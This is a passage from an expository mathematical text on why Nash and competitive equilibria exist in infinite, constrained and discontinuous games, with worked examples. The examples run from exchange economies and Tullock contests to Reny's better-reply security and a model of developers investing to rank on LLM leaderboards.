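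The proof resembles the argument with growing caps. Khan and colleagues restrict players to finite sets of strategies, where Nash's theorem gives mixed equilibria, and enlarge these sets so that every strategy eventually becomes available. The limits they need exist because the set of finitely additive strategies is compact. Each strategy is a list of numbers in [0,1], one for every subset of X, and any product of such intervals is compact. Khan and colleagues define convergence of strategies to mean that the expected value of every bounded function converges, so payoffs don't have to be continuous.

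In Wald's game, suppose both players give every number probability 0. Player 1's payoff then depends on the order of averaging. For each number player 1 could name, player 2's number is larger with probability 1, so player 1's payoff is −1 if we average over player 2's choices first, and 1 if we average over player 1's choices first.

An equilibrium therefore has to include a joint probability over pairs of numbers, as well as the two players' strategies. The joint probability must respect independence, so the probability that player 1's number is in A and player 2's is in B must equal the product of the two individual probabilities. This condition doesn't determine how likely player 1's number is to be the larger one. Khan and colleagues proved that any such joint probability gives an equilibrium, and that player 1's payoff can be any number from −1 to 1. Even a player who gets −1 can't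 gain by naming a particular number, because that number would lose with probability 1.

If the equilibrium must also be a limit of equilibria of finite games, player 1's payoff can only be 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether player 1's largest available number in those games is above, equal to or below player 2's.

The theorem doesn't cover the mutual-encouragement game with b = 1, because its payoffs are unbounded. Replacing each u_i with u_i/(1 + |u_i|) makes them bounded and preserves each player's ranking of pure strategies. The limit of (m, m) as m grows is then a finitely additive equilibrium in which both players receive 1, the upper limit of the new payoff. But any fixed positive effort would also give a player 1 against a partner whose effort is infinitely large. The limit is an equilibrium only because all enormous payoffs are nearly equal on the new scale.

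### The cost of guaranteed existence

Whitmeyer (2026), in *TANSTAAFE*, short for "There Ain't No Such Thing as a Free Equilibrium", shows that a solution that exists in every bounded game can't always ignore strictly dominated strategies. The proof uses a zero-sum game in which each player chooses heads, tails or a whole number n, which has a score of

r_n = n/(2(n + 1)).

The scores are 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, all below 1/2. If both players choose a side of the coin, they play Matching Pennies for a stake of 1. If only one player names a number, that player wins that number's score from the other. If both name numbers, the player with the higher score wins the difference.

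For every number n, n + 1 strictly dominates n because it gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. Heads and tails are not dominated. Deleting the numbers leaves Matching Pennies, where each player chooses heads and tails with equal probability and expects 0. But in the original game, either player could then win 1/4 for certain by choosing the number 1.

The problem goes beyond that mixture. If a solution ignores all the numbers, each player must evaluate choosing 1 as if the rival were certain to choose heads or tails, which makes it worth 1/4. In an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the two players' payoffs add up to 0, so they can't both have an alternative worth more than 0. Whitmeyer concludes that no solution concept can exist in every bounded game, respect this property of zero-sum games, and always ignore the whole set of strictly dominated strategies.

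Whitmeyer shows that in every bounded game with finitely many players, the limits of finite-game equilibria give probability 0 to each strictly dominated strategy. But they can still give probability 1 to the set of all dominated strategies. In the game with coins and numbers, if the largest available number is k, both players choosing k is an equilibrium. As k grows, the limit gives probability 0 to each number but probability 1 to the set of all numbers, all of which are dominated.

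This example also conflicts with Khan and colleagues' claim that equilibria obtained by repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies from the finite games put no probability on the set of deleted strategies. In Whitmeyer's game, deleting dominated strategies from a finite version leaves each player only the largest available number, which they still choose in equilibrium. The limit therefore puts probability 1 on the set of numbers, all of which are dominated in the infinite game. Deletion in the finite games guarantees only that each dominated strategy individually has probability 0.

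## How are choices bounded when only joint resources limit them?

If a good is free, a consumer may want an unlimited amount of it and so have no best response. No cap on demand then gives an invariant box, because the consumer would want more than any cap allows. In their 1954 proof that a competitive economy has an equilibrium, Arrow and Debreu dealt with this by bounding what everyone together could have, rather than what each person would choose.

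### An exchange economy with two goods

Suppose two consumers own two goods and can only trade them. Consumer 1 starts with 0.9 of good 1 and 0.1 of good 2, and consumer 2 starts with 0.1 and 0.9. A consumer with x of good 1 and y of good 2 has utility √(xy), an equal-weight Cobb–Douglas function. Only relative prices matter, so let good 1 cost p and good 2 cost 1 − p. Selling their goods gives the consumers incomes of

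0.1 + 0.8p and 0.9 − 0.8p.

With this utility function, a consumer spends half their income on each good. Since the two incomes add up to 1, total demand for good 1 is 1/(2p). The supply is 1, so the market clears at p = 1/2. Both consumers then have an income of 0.5 and consume (0.5, 0.5), which raises each consumer's utility from 0.3 to 0.5.

To turn this into a game, Debreu and Arrow added a fictitious player, the market participant, who chooses the prices. Let z_1 and z_2 be the amounts by which demand for each good exceeds supply. The market participant's payoff is the value of this excess demand, pz_1 + (1 − p)z_2, so the participant gains by raising the price of whichever good has the larger excess demand. This is a generalized game because the choices consumers can afford depend on p.

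The next table shows demand for good 1 as its price falls. The last column shows demand when each consumer is limited to 2 units of each good.

| p | Consumer 1 wants | Consumer 2 wants | Total with a cap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.01 | 5.4 | 44.6 | 4 |
| 0 | no limit | no limit | 4 |

At p = 0, neither consumer has a best response without the cap. With the cap, each takes 2 units of good 1 and spends all their income on good 2, with one buying 0.1 units and the other 0.9. Demand for good 1 is then 3 units above supply, while the market for good 2 balances. The market participant gets 0 from p = 0 and would get 3 from p = 1, so this isn't an equilibrium. The market participant would also gain by raising p from any other value below 1/2, because demand exceeds supply for good 1 but not for good 2. Above 1/2 the reverse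 is true, and the market participant would gain by lowering p. The capped game therefore has only one equilibrium, at p = 1/2, where both consumers are well below the cap.

The truncation lemma doesn't apply to this argument because it requires every choice above the cap to have an equally good alternative below the cap, whatever the other players do, and this is false at p = 0. The cap changes choices at some prices, but not at the equilibrium prices.

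### Attainable allocations

The cap of 2 is safe because only 1 unit of each good exists. An allocation is attainable if total demand for each good is at most the supply, so nobody has more than 1 unit of any good in an attainable allocation.

A cap that excludes some attainable allocations can create false equilibria. With a cap of 0.4 and p = 1/2, both consumers choose (0.4, 0.4). This leaves 0.2 units of each good unused, so the market participant's payoff is −0.2 at every price and it has no reason to change p. But each consumer has 0.1 of income unspent and would buy more without the cap.

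When firms can produce goods, the attainable allocations may be unbounded. Suppose one firm can turn any amount of good 1 into the same amount of good 2, and another firm can turn it back. If both process the same amount, the total supply doesn't change, however large that amount is, so the available resources don't limit their production plans. Debreu and Arrow excluded this by assuming that production is irreversible, meaning that no combination of production plans can exactly undo another. They also assumed that the firms together can't produce something from nothing, that each firm's set of possible plans is closed and convex, and that doing nothing is always possible.

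These assumptions are enough. A production plan can be written as a list of numbers, with outputs positive and inputs negative. Suppose that attainable plans could grow without limit, and that all the plans in each attainable combination are divided by the size of the largest one. The scaled plans are still possible, because each is a weighted average of the original plan and doing nothing. The initial resources, divided by the same growing number, shrink to zero, so in the limit the firms' plans add up to a list with no net inputs. Because output is impossible without inputs, the total must be zero, so each firm's plan exactly reverses the sum of the others. Irreversibility then makes every plan zero, but at least one has size 1 after the division, which is a contradiction. Consumption is also bounded, because production and initial resources are.

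### The proof step by step

The general proof follows the same path as the example:

1. Enclose the attainable plans in a cube that is large enough to contain all of them in its interior.
2. Restrict every consumer and firm to plans in the cube. Consumers maximise utility within their budgets, which include their shares of the firms' profits, and firms maximise profit.
3. Add the market participant, who chooses non-negative prices that add up to 1.
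4. Apply Debreu's 1952 theorem to this capped game to get an equilibrium.
5. Add up the consumers' budgets. Nobody spends more than their income, so the value of excess demand is at most zero at the equilibrium prices. The market participant can't do better at any other prices, including prices that put all the weight on a single good. Demand therefore doesn't exceed supply for any good, so the equilibrium plans are attainable and lie in the interior of the cube.
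6. Suppose a consumer could afford a better plan outside the cube. Moving a small part of the way towards it would keep the consumer inside the cube and within budget, and would already be an improvement. That contradicts the equilibrium of the capped game. The same argument works for firms, because profit is linear in the production plan.

Any good left over in equilibrium must also have a price of zero. Consumers always want more of something, so they spend their whole income, and the total value of excess demand is zero. A surplus good with a positive price would make that total negative.

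### The preference assumption

In step 6, quasi-concave utility isn't enough. Debreu and Arrow assumed that if a plan x is better than a plan x′, then

u(tx + (1 − t)x′) > u(x′) for every t between 0 and 1.

With this property, any move part of the way towards something better is itself an improvement, which is why a cap that doesn't bind was harmless. Together with continuity, the property implies quasi-concavity. It is weaker than strict quasi-concavity, since a consumer who cares only about the total x + y satisfies this property but not strict quasi-concavity.

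Suppose instead that a single consumer owns 1 unit of each good and cares only about good 1, with utility

min(x, 1) + max(0, x − 2).

As in the earlier example with this formula, the utility function is quasi-concave but flat between 1 and 2, and a better plan always exists. With a cap of 2, keeping (1,1) is a best choice for the consumer at every price, and since supply equals demand, every price is also a best choice for the market participant. Without the cap, a consumer at p = 0.2 can spend their income of 1 on 5 units of good 1, which raises utility from 1 to 4. Only the capped equilibria with p at least 1/2 remain equilibria without the cap, because at those prices the consumer can't afford more than 2 units of good 1.

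The assumption that consumers always want more can be weakened to the assumption that no attainable plan fully satisfies any consumer. The proof therefore allows for consumers whom some plan would fully satisfy, as long as the economy can't provide that plan.

### Why everyone needs some of every good

Debreu's theorem requires each player's options to vary continuously. For a consumer, this means that after a small change in prices, there must be affordable plans near any plan that was affordable before. A plan that cost less than the consumer's income remains affordable. If it cost exactly that much, the consumer can move slightly towards a cheaper plan, if one exists.

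Debreu and Arrow guaranteed this by assuming that each consumer could live on less than their initial stock of every good. Some price is always positive, so everyone has something of value to spare. Without this assumption, an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose that consumer 1 owns 1 unit of each good and wants only good 2, while consumer 2 owns 1 unit of good 1 and wants only good 1. If both prices are positive, consumer 1 sells good 1 and wants

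1 + p/(1 − p)

units of good 2, which is more than the 1 unit that exists. If either good is free, someone wants an unlimited amount of it. No price clears both markets.

A cap doesn't help. With a cap of 3, consumer 2 can afford only 1 unit of good 1 at any positive price, however low, but takes 3 units when the price reaches zero. Giving consumer 2 just 0.1 units of good 2 removes the jump. The equilibrium price is then p = 1/11, consumer 1 gets all 1.1 units of good 2, and consumer 2 gets both units of good 1. (Debreu and Arrow cite an earlier example by Wald, in which each person starts with only one good and no equilibrium exists.)

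They called their assumption "clearly unrealistic" and weakened it in a second theorem, where each person only has to be able to supply some kind of labour that always helps to produce a good everyone wants. The theorem has further conditions, including that the economy can produce a surplus of everything. The proof truncates prices as well as quantities. It first keeps the price of every such kind of labour at or above some ε > 0, so that everyone has an income, and then shows that this floor doesn't bind for some ε.

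### Games with a shared constraint

In the exchange economy, consumers may ask for more than exists, and equilibrium prices keep total demand within supply. Other models make the joint limit a rule of the game. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, studied such games. A set X contains all permitted strategy profiles, and each player i may choose any s_i for which (s_i, s_{-i}) belongs to X. An equilibrium is a profile in X from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy while keeping the profile in X. Rosen proved that an equilibrium exists if X is nonempty, compact and convex, and each player's payoff is continuous, and concave in that player's own strategy.

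In the duopoly with a shared pipeline, for example, X is the set of pairs of non-negative outputs that add up to at most 6, and every pair that adds up to exactly 6 is an equilibrium. X bounds both firms' outputs, so no truncation is necessary.

Rosen's theorem doesn't follow directly from Debreu's, because a player's options can jump even when X is convex. In an example by Calderón and Cotrina, player 1 chooses a point in a half-disc whose curved edge passes through the origin, and player 2 chooses a height. X is the smallest convex set that contains the half-disc at height 0 and a vertical line of length 1 above the origin. If player 1 chooses the origin, player 2 can choose any height from 0 to 1. If player 1 chooses any other point on the curved edge, however close to the origin, player 2 can choose only 0. Such jumps can't happen when there are two players who each choose a single number.

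Calderón and Cotrina instead derived Rosen's theorem from the ordinary existence theorem, using an auxiliary game with two new players who both choose profiles from X. The first chooses x and wants to match the second's choice, y. The second maximises

Σ_i u_i(y_i, x_{-i}).

This sum is concave in y because each term is, so the auxiliary game has an equilibrium, where x = y. If some original player could gain by switching to another permitted strategy, the second new player could raise the sum by making the same change. So x is an equilibrium of Rosen's game.

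For the pipeline, this method finds only (3,3). There, each firm's marginal profit is 12 − 6 − 3 = 3, so an extra unit of capacity is worth the same to both. At (5,1) the marginal profits are 1 and 5, and the second new player would shift capacity to firm 2. Dutang calls points like (3,3) variational or normalised equilibria. When players share a constraint, Rosen's uniqueness result for strictly concave games gives one normalised equilibrium for each choice of weights on the players, but the game can still have many equilibria.

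The auxiliary game relies on concave payoffs, because a sum of quasi-concave payoffs may not be quasi-concave. Bueno, Calderon and Cotrina (2022), in *A note on coupled constraint Nash games*, proved existence for quasi-concave payoffs without adding them up. For each player, they considered the directions that point away from all the strategies the player prefers. These directions depend only on how the player ranks strategies, and they can be combined into a variational inequality on X.

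Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, also dropped the convexity of X. Suppose two players choose numbers in [0,1], and

(s_1 − 1/2)(s_2 − 1/2)

must lie between 1/111 and 1/11. The permitted set consists of two separate curved strips, so Rosen's theorem doesn't apply. Debreu's doesn't either, because a player whose rival chooses 1/2 has no permitted strategy at all. Jordan and Kamgarpour proved that an equilibrium exists if payoffs and constraints are concave in each player's own strategy and, wherever constraints bind, every player can move in a direction that relaxes all of them at once. Their proof lets the players respond in turn, since simultaneous responses could take them outside X.

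### When the shared set is unbounded

If X is closed and convex but unbounded, the joint limit no longer bounds anyone's choices, and truncation returns. Calderón and Cotrina keep only the permitted profiles within some distance ρ of the origin and give three conditions under which this is valid. They work with costs, which are payoffs with the sign reversed. Let c_i be player i's cost, and let |x| be the distance of a profile x from the origin. Costs are continuous, and at least one permitted profile lies within ρ. An equilibrium exists in each of these cases:

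- **C0, with convex costs.** For every x in X with |x| = ρ, there is a single profile y in X with |y| < ρ such that c_i(y_i, x_{-i}) ≤ c_i(x) for every player i.
- **C1, with semi-strictly quasi-convex costs.** For every x in X with |x| = ρ, each player i can move alone to a permitted profile (y_i, x_{-i}) at a distance of less than ρ, without raising their cost.
- **C2, with quasi-convex costs.** For every x in X with |x| > ρ, each player i can move alone to a permitted profile (y_i, x_{-i}) within distance ρ, without raising their cost.

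Each proof starts from an equilibrium x* of the truncated game and supposes that some player would gain by moving to a profile outside the ball of radius ρ. With quasi-convex costs, moving only part of the way might bring no gain, so checking the edge of the ball cannot rule out a gain beyond it. C2 is therefore a direct comparison between profiles outside the ball and profiles inside it, like condition 1 of the truncation lemma.

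Under semi-strict quasi-convexity, moving only part of the way towards a better profile also lowers the player's cost, so a condition on the edge of the ball is enough. If x* is inside the ball, a small step towards the better profile stays inside. If x* is on the edge, that step might leave the ball, but C1 provides another starting point, strictly inside and no worse than x*. A small step from there towards the better profile stays in the ball and gives the player a lower cost than x*.

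Under C0, all the players move to y together. The profile (y_i, x_{-i}), in which only player i has moved, may lie outside X, so the proof can't treat the players one at a time. It instead uses the Nikaido–Isoda function, which is the sum of the players' separate gains, and takes a small step from y towards a profile where that sum is positive. The step works only if the sum is concave, which convex costs guarantee. *Coerciveness condition for quasi-equilibrium problems* (2019) also combines the Nikaido–Isoda function with convex costs, for generalized games in which players may have different constraints.

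For example, suppose two towns on a river must together build at least 2 units of flood defences, and a town that builds s_i pays s_i². X contains every pair of non-negative numbers with s_1 + s_2 ≥ 2, so it is unbounded. C0 holds with ρ = 3. If |x| = 3, the two numbers in x add up to at least 3, so y = (2/3)x still provides at least 2 units. The point y is at distance 2 from the origin, and neither town pays more at y than at x. An equilibrium therefore exists, and every pair in X that adds up to exactly 2 is one.

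C1 and C2, as printed, do not hold here. If town 1 builds 3 or more units and town 2 builds nothing, town 2 can't bring the profile closer to the origin. But the proofs use these conditions only for a player who would gain by leaving the ball, and neither town would, since building more only raises its costs.

C0 and C1 can also differ because of the shared constraint. Let X be the set of pairs of positive numbers whose product is at least 1. From (2,2), either player can move alone to 3/4, since 2 × 3/4 = 1.5, but they can't both do so, since 3/4 × 3/4 is about 0.56. Moves that are permitted one at a time therefore may not combine into the single profile y that C0 requires.

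*A Class of Quasi-Variational Inequalities with Unbounded Constraint Maps* (2023) likewise proves existence for convex, possibly unbounded shared sets under a coercivity condition. Blagojević and Schütte argue that when a theorem seems not to need compactness, its other assumptions always supply it. In the flood defence example, they supply it only for the part of X that the proof uses. X itself is unbounded, and the towns can build as much as they like.

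## How does the argument run in models of contests, where payoffs may jump?

In a contest, players spend money or effort to improve their chances of winning a prize, and losers don't get their spending back. Lobbying, lawsuits and research races are common examples. Spending usually has no upper limit, so the strategy sets are [0,∞). But a player who spends more than the prize is worth ends up worse off even if they win, so spending can be capped at the prize's value. The capped strategy sets are compact, but payoffs may still jump or have two peaks.

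### A smooth contest

Suppose that two players compete for a prize worth 10. Player i spends x_i and wins with probability (x_i + 1)/(x_1 + x_2 + 2), so

u_i(x_1, x_2) = 10(x_i + 1)/(x_1 + x_2 + 2) − x_i.

Because of the added ones, a player who spends nothing still has some chance of winning, and so gets a positive payoff. Spending 10 or more gives a negative payoff, since winning is never certain. Spending zero therefore strictly dominates spending 10 or more, so we can restrict both players to [0,10].

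Payoffs are continuous on this range because the denominator is at least 2. The slope of player 1's payoff in x_1 is

10(x_2 + 1)/(x_1 + x_2 + 2)² − 1,

which falls as x_1 rises, so the payoff is strictly concave in x_1. By the truncation lemma, the original game has an equilibrium. Because the dominance is strict, the truncation doesn't lose any equilibria either.

If both players spend something in equilibrium, both slopes are zero, so x_1 + 1 and x_2 + 1 both equal (x_1 + x_2 + 2)²/10. If t is their common value, 10t = 4t², so t = 2.5 and each player spends 1.5. Each wins half the time and expects 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. Against a rival who spends 1.5, spending 1 would give 3.44 and spending 2 would give 3.45.

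The cap of 10 is much larger than necessary. Player 1's best response is √(10(x_2 + 1)) − x_2 − 2, or zero if this is negative, and it never exceeds 1.5.

### Tullock's contest

Without the added ones, player i wins with probability x_i/(x_1 + x_2). This is undefined when both players spend nothing, so each is then usually assumed to win with probability one half. Ewerhart credits the model to Gordon Tullock, who published it in 1980 as a model of a political contest.

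The cap of 10 still works, because a player who spends more than 10 gets a negative payoff and a player who spends nothing gets at least 0. Payoffs are also still concave in a player's own spending, even against a rival who spends nothing, since a concave function can jump down at the end of an interval. Only continuity fails, and it fails only at (0,0), where each player expects 5. If player 1 spends 0.01 instead, player 1 gets 9.99 and player 2 gets 0.

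That single jump breaks the proof from Kakutani's theorem. Against a rival who spends nothing, a player gets 9.99 from spending 0.01, 9.999 from spending 0.001, and only 5 from spending nothing, so no best response exists. Capping spending doesn't help, because the jump is at zero.

In this game we can also exclude the lowest spending levels. The best response to a rival who spends y, with y between 0 and 10, is √(10y) − y. This is 2.16 when y = 1, rises to 2.5 when y = 2.5, and then falls. So if the rival spends between 1 and 2.5, the best response is also in that range. The interval [1, 2.5] therefore gives an invariant box on which payoffs are continuous and concave, and the truncation lemma applies. Setting x = √(10x) − x gives the equilibrium (2.5, 2.5), in which each player's expected payoff is 2.5.

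This argument relies on a formula for best responses. Another method, which needs no formula, smooths out the jump in payoffs and then takes the limit as the smoothing goes to zero.

### Smoothing the jump

For a small ε > 0, let player i win with probability

(x_i + ε)/(x_1 + x_2 + 2ε).

The smooth contest above is the case ε = 1. For any ε below 2.5, the same algebra gives an equilibrium in which each player spends 2.5 − ε, which is 2.4 when ε = 0.1 and 2.49 when ε = 0.01. As ε goes to zero, these equilibria converge to (2.5, 2.5).

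To show without a formula that the limit is an equilibrium, we must first check that the smoothed equilibria stay away from the jump at (0,0). If player 2 spends at least as much as player 1, the slope of player 1's payoff is at least 2.5/(x_2 + ε) − 1. This is positive when x_2 + ε is below 2.5, so player 1 would gain by spending more. The larger amount in every smoothed equilibrium is therefore at least 2.5 − ε, and the limit can't be (0,0).

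Payoffs are continuous at every other profile, so the players' equilibrium payoffs converge. The payoff from any fixed positive alternative also converges, so the inequalities that rule out gains from positive alternatives still hold in the limit. Switching to zero can't help either, because a tiny positive amount does at least almost as well as zero against every rival.

The check on the limit is necessary. Suppose that player 2 has no money to spend. Each smoothed game then has an equilibrium, in which player 1 spends √(10ε) − 2ε, or about 0.098 when ε = 0.001. This amount converges to 0 as ε vanishes. But in the original contest, spending 0 gives player 1 only 5, while any tiny positive amount gives almost 10. The limit is therefore not an equilibrium of the original contest, which in fact has none.

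### Two theorems of Dasgupta and Maskin

General theorems can replace this kind of case-by-case argument. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin published two of them in 1986, and Reny reviews both.

Their theorem on pure equilibria keeps compact, convex strategy sets and quasi-concave payoffs but replaces continuity with two weaker requirements. Each player's payoff must be upper semicontinuous, meaning that it never drops suddenly in the limit as profiles converge. The highest payoff available to each player must also vary continuously with the rivals' strategies.

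Tullock's contest meets only the requirement on the highest payoff. Against a rival who spends y, the highest payoff is (√10 − √y)², which converges to 10 as y goes to zero. Upper semicontinuity fails because player 1 gets 9.99 at (0.01, 0) and 9.999 at (0.001, 0), but only 5 at (0, 0).

Their theorem on mixed equilibria does apply. In outline, it requires that:

- a player loses almost nothing by replacing a strategy with a random choice from a small interval around it;
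- payoffs jump only along finitely many lines of a simple kind, such as the line on which both players choose the same number;
- the sum of the players' payoffs is upper semicontinuous.

In Tullock's contest the only jump is at (0,0), where a player gains by choosing a small random amount instead of zero. The payoffs add up to 10 − x_1 − x_2, which is continuous because one player's loss at the jump is the other's gain. So a mixed equilibrium exists. In that equilibrium neither player spends zero for certain, since the other would then have no best response. Each player therefore faces a rival who sometimes spends a positive amount, which makes the player's expected payoff strictly concave. Each then has only one best response, so the equilibrium must be pure.

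The mixed theorem is more useful when small differences in spending have a large effect. Suppose that player i wins with probability x_i^r/(x_1^r + x_2^r), where r measures how decisive spending is. With a prize of 10, the slope conditions give 2.5r for each player. When r = 2, this is 5, and a player's payoff against a rival who spends 5 is

−x(x − 5)²/(x² + 25).

This is 0 at x = 0 and x = 5 and negative everywhere else, so (5,5) is an equilibrium even though payoffs aren't quasi-concave. When r = 3, a pure equilibrium would require each player to spend 7.5 for an expected prize of 5. Each would rather drop out, so no pure equilibrium exists. Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem guarantees a mixed one but doesn't give a formula for it. Ewerhart noted that after several decades, equilibria of Tullock's model had been described explicitly only for lower values of r and for a limiting case.

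### Reny's better-reply security

In 1999 Philip Reny introduced a condition that covers many more games with pure equilibria. Player i can secure a payoff α at a profile s if one of i's strategies gives i at least α against s_{-i} and against all nearby choices by the rivals. A game is better-reply secure if, whenever profiles s^m converge to a profile s that is not an equilibrium and the players' payoffs at s^m converge to α_1, …, α_n, some player i can secure more than α_i at s.

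Reny proved that a game has a pure equilibrium if it is better-reply secure, its strategy sets are compact and convex, and its payoffs are bounded and quasi-concave. Games with continuous payoffs are always better-reply secure, because a strategy that brings a player a gain still brings nearly the same gain when rivals change their strategies slightly.

The proof is by contradiction. If no profile were an equilibrium, then around every profile some player would have an improvement that remains one when the rivals change their strategies slightly. Reny combines these improvements into a correspondence with a fixed point. At the fixed point, some player's strategy would have to be strictly better than itself.

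We can now check the condition for Tullock's contest on [0,10]:

1. Take a profile other than (0,0) that isn't an equilibrium. Payoffs are continuous there, so each α_i equals u_i(s). Some player can gain by switching, and can do so with a positive amount. The payoff from a fixed positive amount varies continuously with the rival's spending, so the player can secure more than α_i.
2. Now let profiles converge to (0,0). The two payoffs add up to 10 minus total spending, so α_1 + α_2 = 10 and at least one player has α_i ≤ 5. That player can spend 1, which gives at least 10/1.1 − 1, or about 8.1, as long as the rival spends no more than 0.1. So the player can secure more than α_i.

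The contest is therefore better-reply secure and has a pure equilibrium on [0,10]. Zero is at least as good as any amount above 10, so this is still an equilibrium when we remove the cap. This last step of the truncation argument does not require continuity.

Two simpler conditions together imply better-reply security. A game is payoff secure if, at every strategy profile, each player can secure almost their current payoff. It is reciprocally upper semicontinuous if, whenever one player's payoff drops in the limit, another's rises. Tullock's contest has both properties.

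Reny gives an auction that is better-reply secure without being reciprocally upper semicontinuous. Two bidders have private values spread evenly between 1 and 3, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose both bid just under 1 when their value is at most 2, and exactly 1 when it is higher. As the lower bid approaches 1, each bidder's expected payoff approaches 5/8. In the limit, both always bid 1, a coin toss decides the winner, and each expects only 1/2. Both payoffs drop because the bidder with the higher value is no longer more likely to win. But a bidder can secure 3/4, which is more than 5/8, by always bidding 9/8.

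### Games where these conditions fail

Payoff security is not enough by itself. In an example by Carmona (2003), in *On the Existence of Equilibria in Discontinuous Games*, two players choose x_1 and x_2 in [0,1] and receive the following payoffs:

| | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | if x_1 + x_2 ≤ 1/2 | if x_1 ≤ 1/2 and x_2 > 0 |
| 1 | in all other cases | if x_1 ≤ 1/2 and x_2 = 0, or x_1 > 1/2 and x_2 ≤ 1/2 |
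| 2 | if x_1 = 0 and x_2 > 1/2 | if x_1 > 1/2 and x_2 > 1/2 |

Each payoff is quasi-concave in the player's own number, and the game is payoff secure, but it has no equilibrium. If x_1 is at most 1/2, player 2 chooses 0, and player 1 then wants a number above 1/2. If x_1 is above 1/2, player 2 also chooses a number above 1/2, and player 1 then wants 0. Approximate equilibria don't exist either, because payoffs are whole numbers and someone can always gain at least 1.

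Better-reply security fails at (1/2, 0). As x_1 approaches 1/2 from above with x_2 fixed at 0, both players get 1. At (1/2, 0) itself, player 1 gets 0 and player 2 still gets 1. Player 1 would gain by raising x_1, so this point is not an equilibrium, but neither player can secure more than 1. Carmona also gives a game that is reciprocally upper semicontinuous but not payoff secure, and it has no equilibrium either.

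If payoffs aren't quasi-concave, even a mixed equilibrium may not exist. Carmona discusses a game that Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published in 1957, in which two players again choose numbers in [0,1]. Player 1 loses 1 to player 2 if x_2 is strictly between x_1 and x_1 + 1/2, ties if x_2 equals either endpoint, and wins 1 otherwise. The game is payoff secure and zero-sum, but it has no equilibrium, pure or mixed. Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem doesn't apply because player 1 ties at (1,1) but would lose with any number just below 1, so replacing 1 with a random number near it lowers player 1's payoff.

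Conversely, a game can have an equilibrium without being better-reply secure. *Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Nessah and Tian, 2014) gives an example in which each player chooses a number in [0,1] and receives that number, plus 1 if the rival's number is above 1/2 and minus 1 otherwise. Both players choose 1 in equilibrium, since each player's payoff rises with their own number. But as both numbers approach 1/2 from above, payoffs approach 3/2. Neither player can secure more than 0 there, because the rival might choose 1/2 or less, so the game is not better-reply secure.

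### Contests on several fronts

In the contests of *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes*, payoffs jump at zero effort and may not be quasi-concave. Two contestants fight several Tullock battles at once, and each contestant's share of the prize depends on how many they win. If neither makes any effort, they split the prize equally, but a contestant who makes even a tiny effort in all the battles against an inactive rival wins them all.

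Under majority rule, the contestant who wins more battles takes the whole prize. With six battles, equal costs and r = 1, each contestant would spend 15/32 of the prize under the slope conditions. With seven battles, each would spend 35/64, which is more than the half of the prize they expect to win. Each would then rather withdraw, so the equilibrium has to be mixed.

The existence proof has four steps:

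1. It caps total effort, using the dominance argument described earlier.
2. It adds ε to both contestants' efforts, which removes the jump.
3. It adds each contestant's cost to the other's payoff. This doesn't change anyone's best responses, because no contestant controls the other's cost, but the two payoffs now have a constant sum. The minimax theorem for such games then gives a mixed equilibrium.
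4. It lets ε go to zero. The mixed strategies have a limit because efforts lie in compact intervals. The comparisons with positive efforts survive in the limit, and zero effort is no better than a tiny positive one.

The device in step 3 also shows that the equilibria of the two simple contests are unique. In a two-player constant-sum game, equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, so if (x_1, x_2) and (y_1, y_2) are equilibria, then (x_1, y_2) is one too. Both x_1 and y_1 are then best responses to y_2. But payoffs are strictly concave, so player 1 has only one best response to y_2, and x_1 = y_1. The same argument gives x_2 = y_2.

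In *Distributional Competition*, Whitmeyer (2026) applies Reny's results to contests in which players choose how risky to be. Each player chooses a probability distribution over performance levels between 0 and 1, at a cost that depends on the whole distribution. Payoffs jump when two players perform equally well, but the total prize varies continuously, and players can make ties negligible by spreading their performance slightly. Moving probability from 0 to 1 costs more than the largest possible prize, so no best response puts any probability on 1, and the upper limit is therefore harmless.

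### Investment to win leaderboard comparisons

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, apply the existence theorem to competition among companies that develop large language models. Some public leaderboards rank these models by having people choose the better of two models' answers to the same question. To study when this competition leads developers to build models with similar strengths, Raman, Fang and Chen first have to show that the game has an equilibrium.

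There are N developers and K capabilities, such as mathematics and coding. Developer i chooses a list x_i of non-negative investments, which a function F_i turns into a level of each capability. The payoff is the developer's average win rate minus the cost of its investments:

u_i(x) = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} Σ_k w_k σ(F_i(x_i)_k − F_j(x_j)_k) − c(Σ_k x_{i,k}).

Here w_k is the weight of capability k, and the weights add up to 1. σ(z) is the probability of winning a comparison with a lead of z. It rises smoothly with z, lies between 0 and 1, and satisfies σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1. The cost c starts at zero and rises without limit.

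The smooth contest at the start of this section is the special case with two developers, one capability, F_i(x_i) = log(1 + x_i), c(x) = x/10 and the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}). Developer 1's win rate is then (x_1 + 1)/(x_1 + x_2 + 2), and its payoff is one tenth of player 1's payoff in that contest.

Strategy sets are unbounded, so Raman and colleagues truncate them. A win rate can't exceed 1, so a developer whose costs exceed 1 has a negative payoff and would do better by investing nothing, which gives a payoff of at least 0. Each developer can therefore be limited to investments that add up to at most c^{-1}(1), the total that costs exactly 1. These investments form a compact convex set.

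Concavity takes more work because σ is S-shaped. When a developer is far behind, each further gain in capability raises its win rate by more than the last. For concavity, returns to investment have to diminish fast enough to offset this. Let f(x) be the capability that an investment of x produces, and let ρ be the least upper bound of σ″(z)/σ′(z) over all z. Against a rival with capability y, the second derivative of the win rate is

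σ′(f(x) − y)f″(x) + σ″(f(x) − y)f′(x)² ≤ σ′(f(x) − y)[f″(x) + ρf′(x)²],

so it is never positive if

−f″(x) ≥ ρf′(x)².

With several kinds of investment, the same inequality must hold for each capability in every direction in which the developer could change its investments. If c is also convex, payoffs are concave, and Raman and colleagues use what they call the "Debreu–Fan–Glicksberg" theorem to prove that a pure equilibrium exists.

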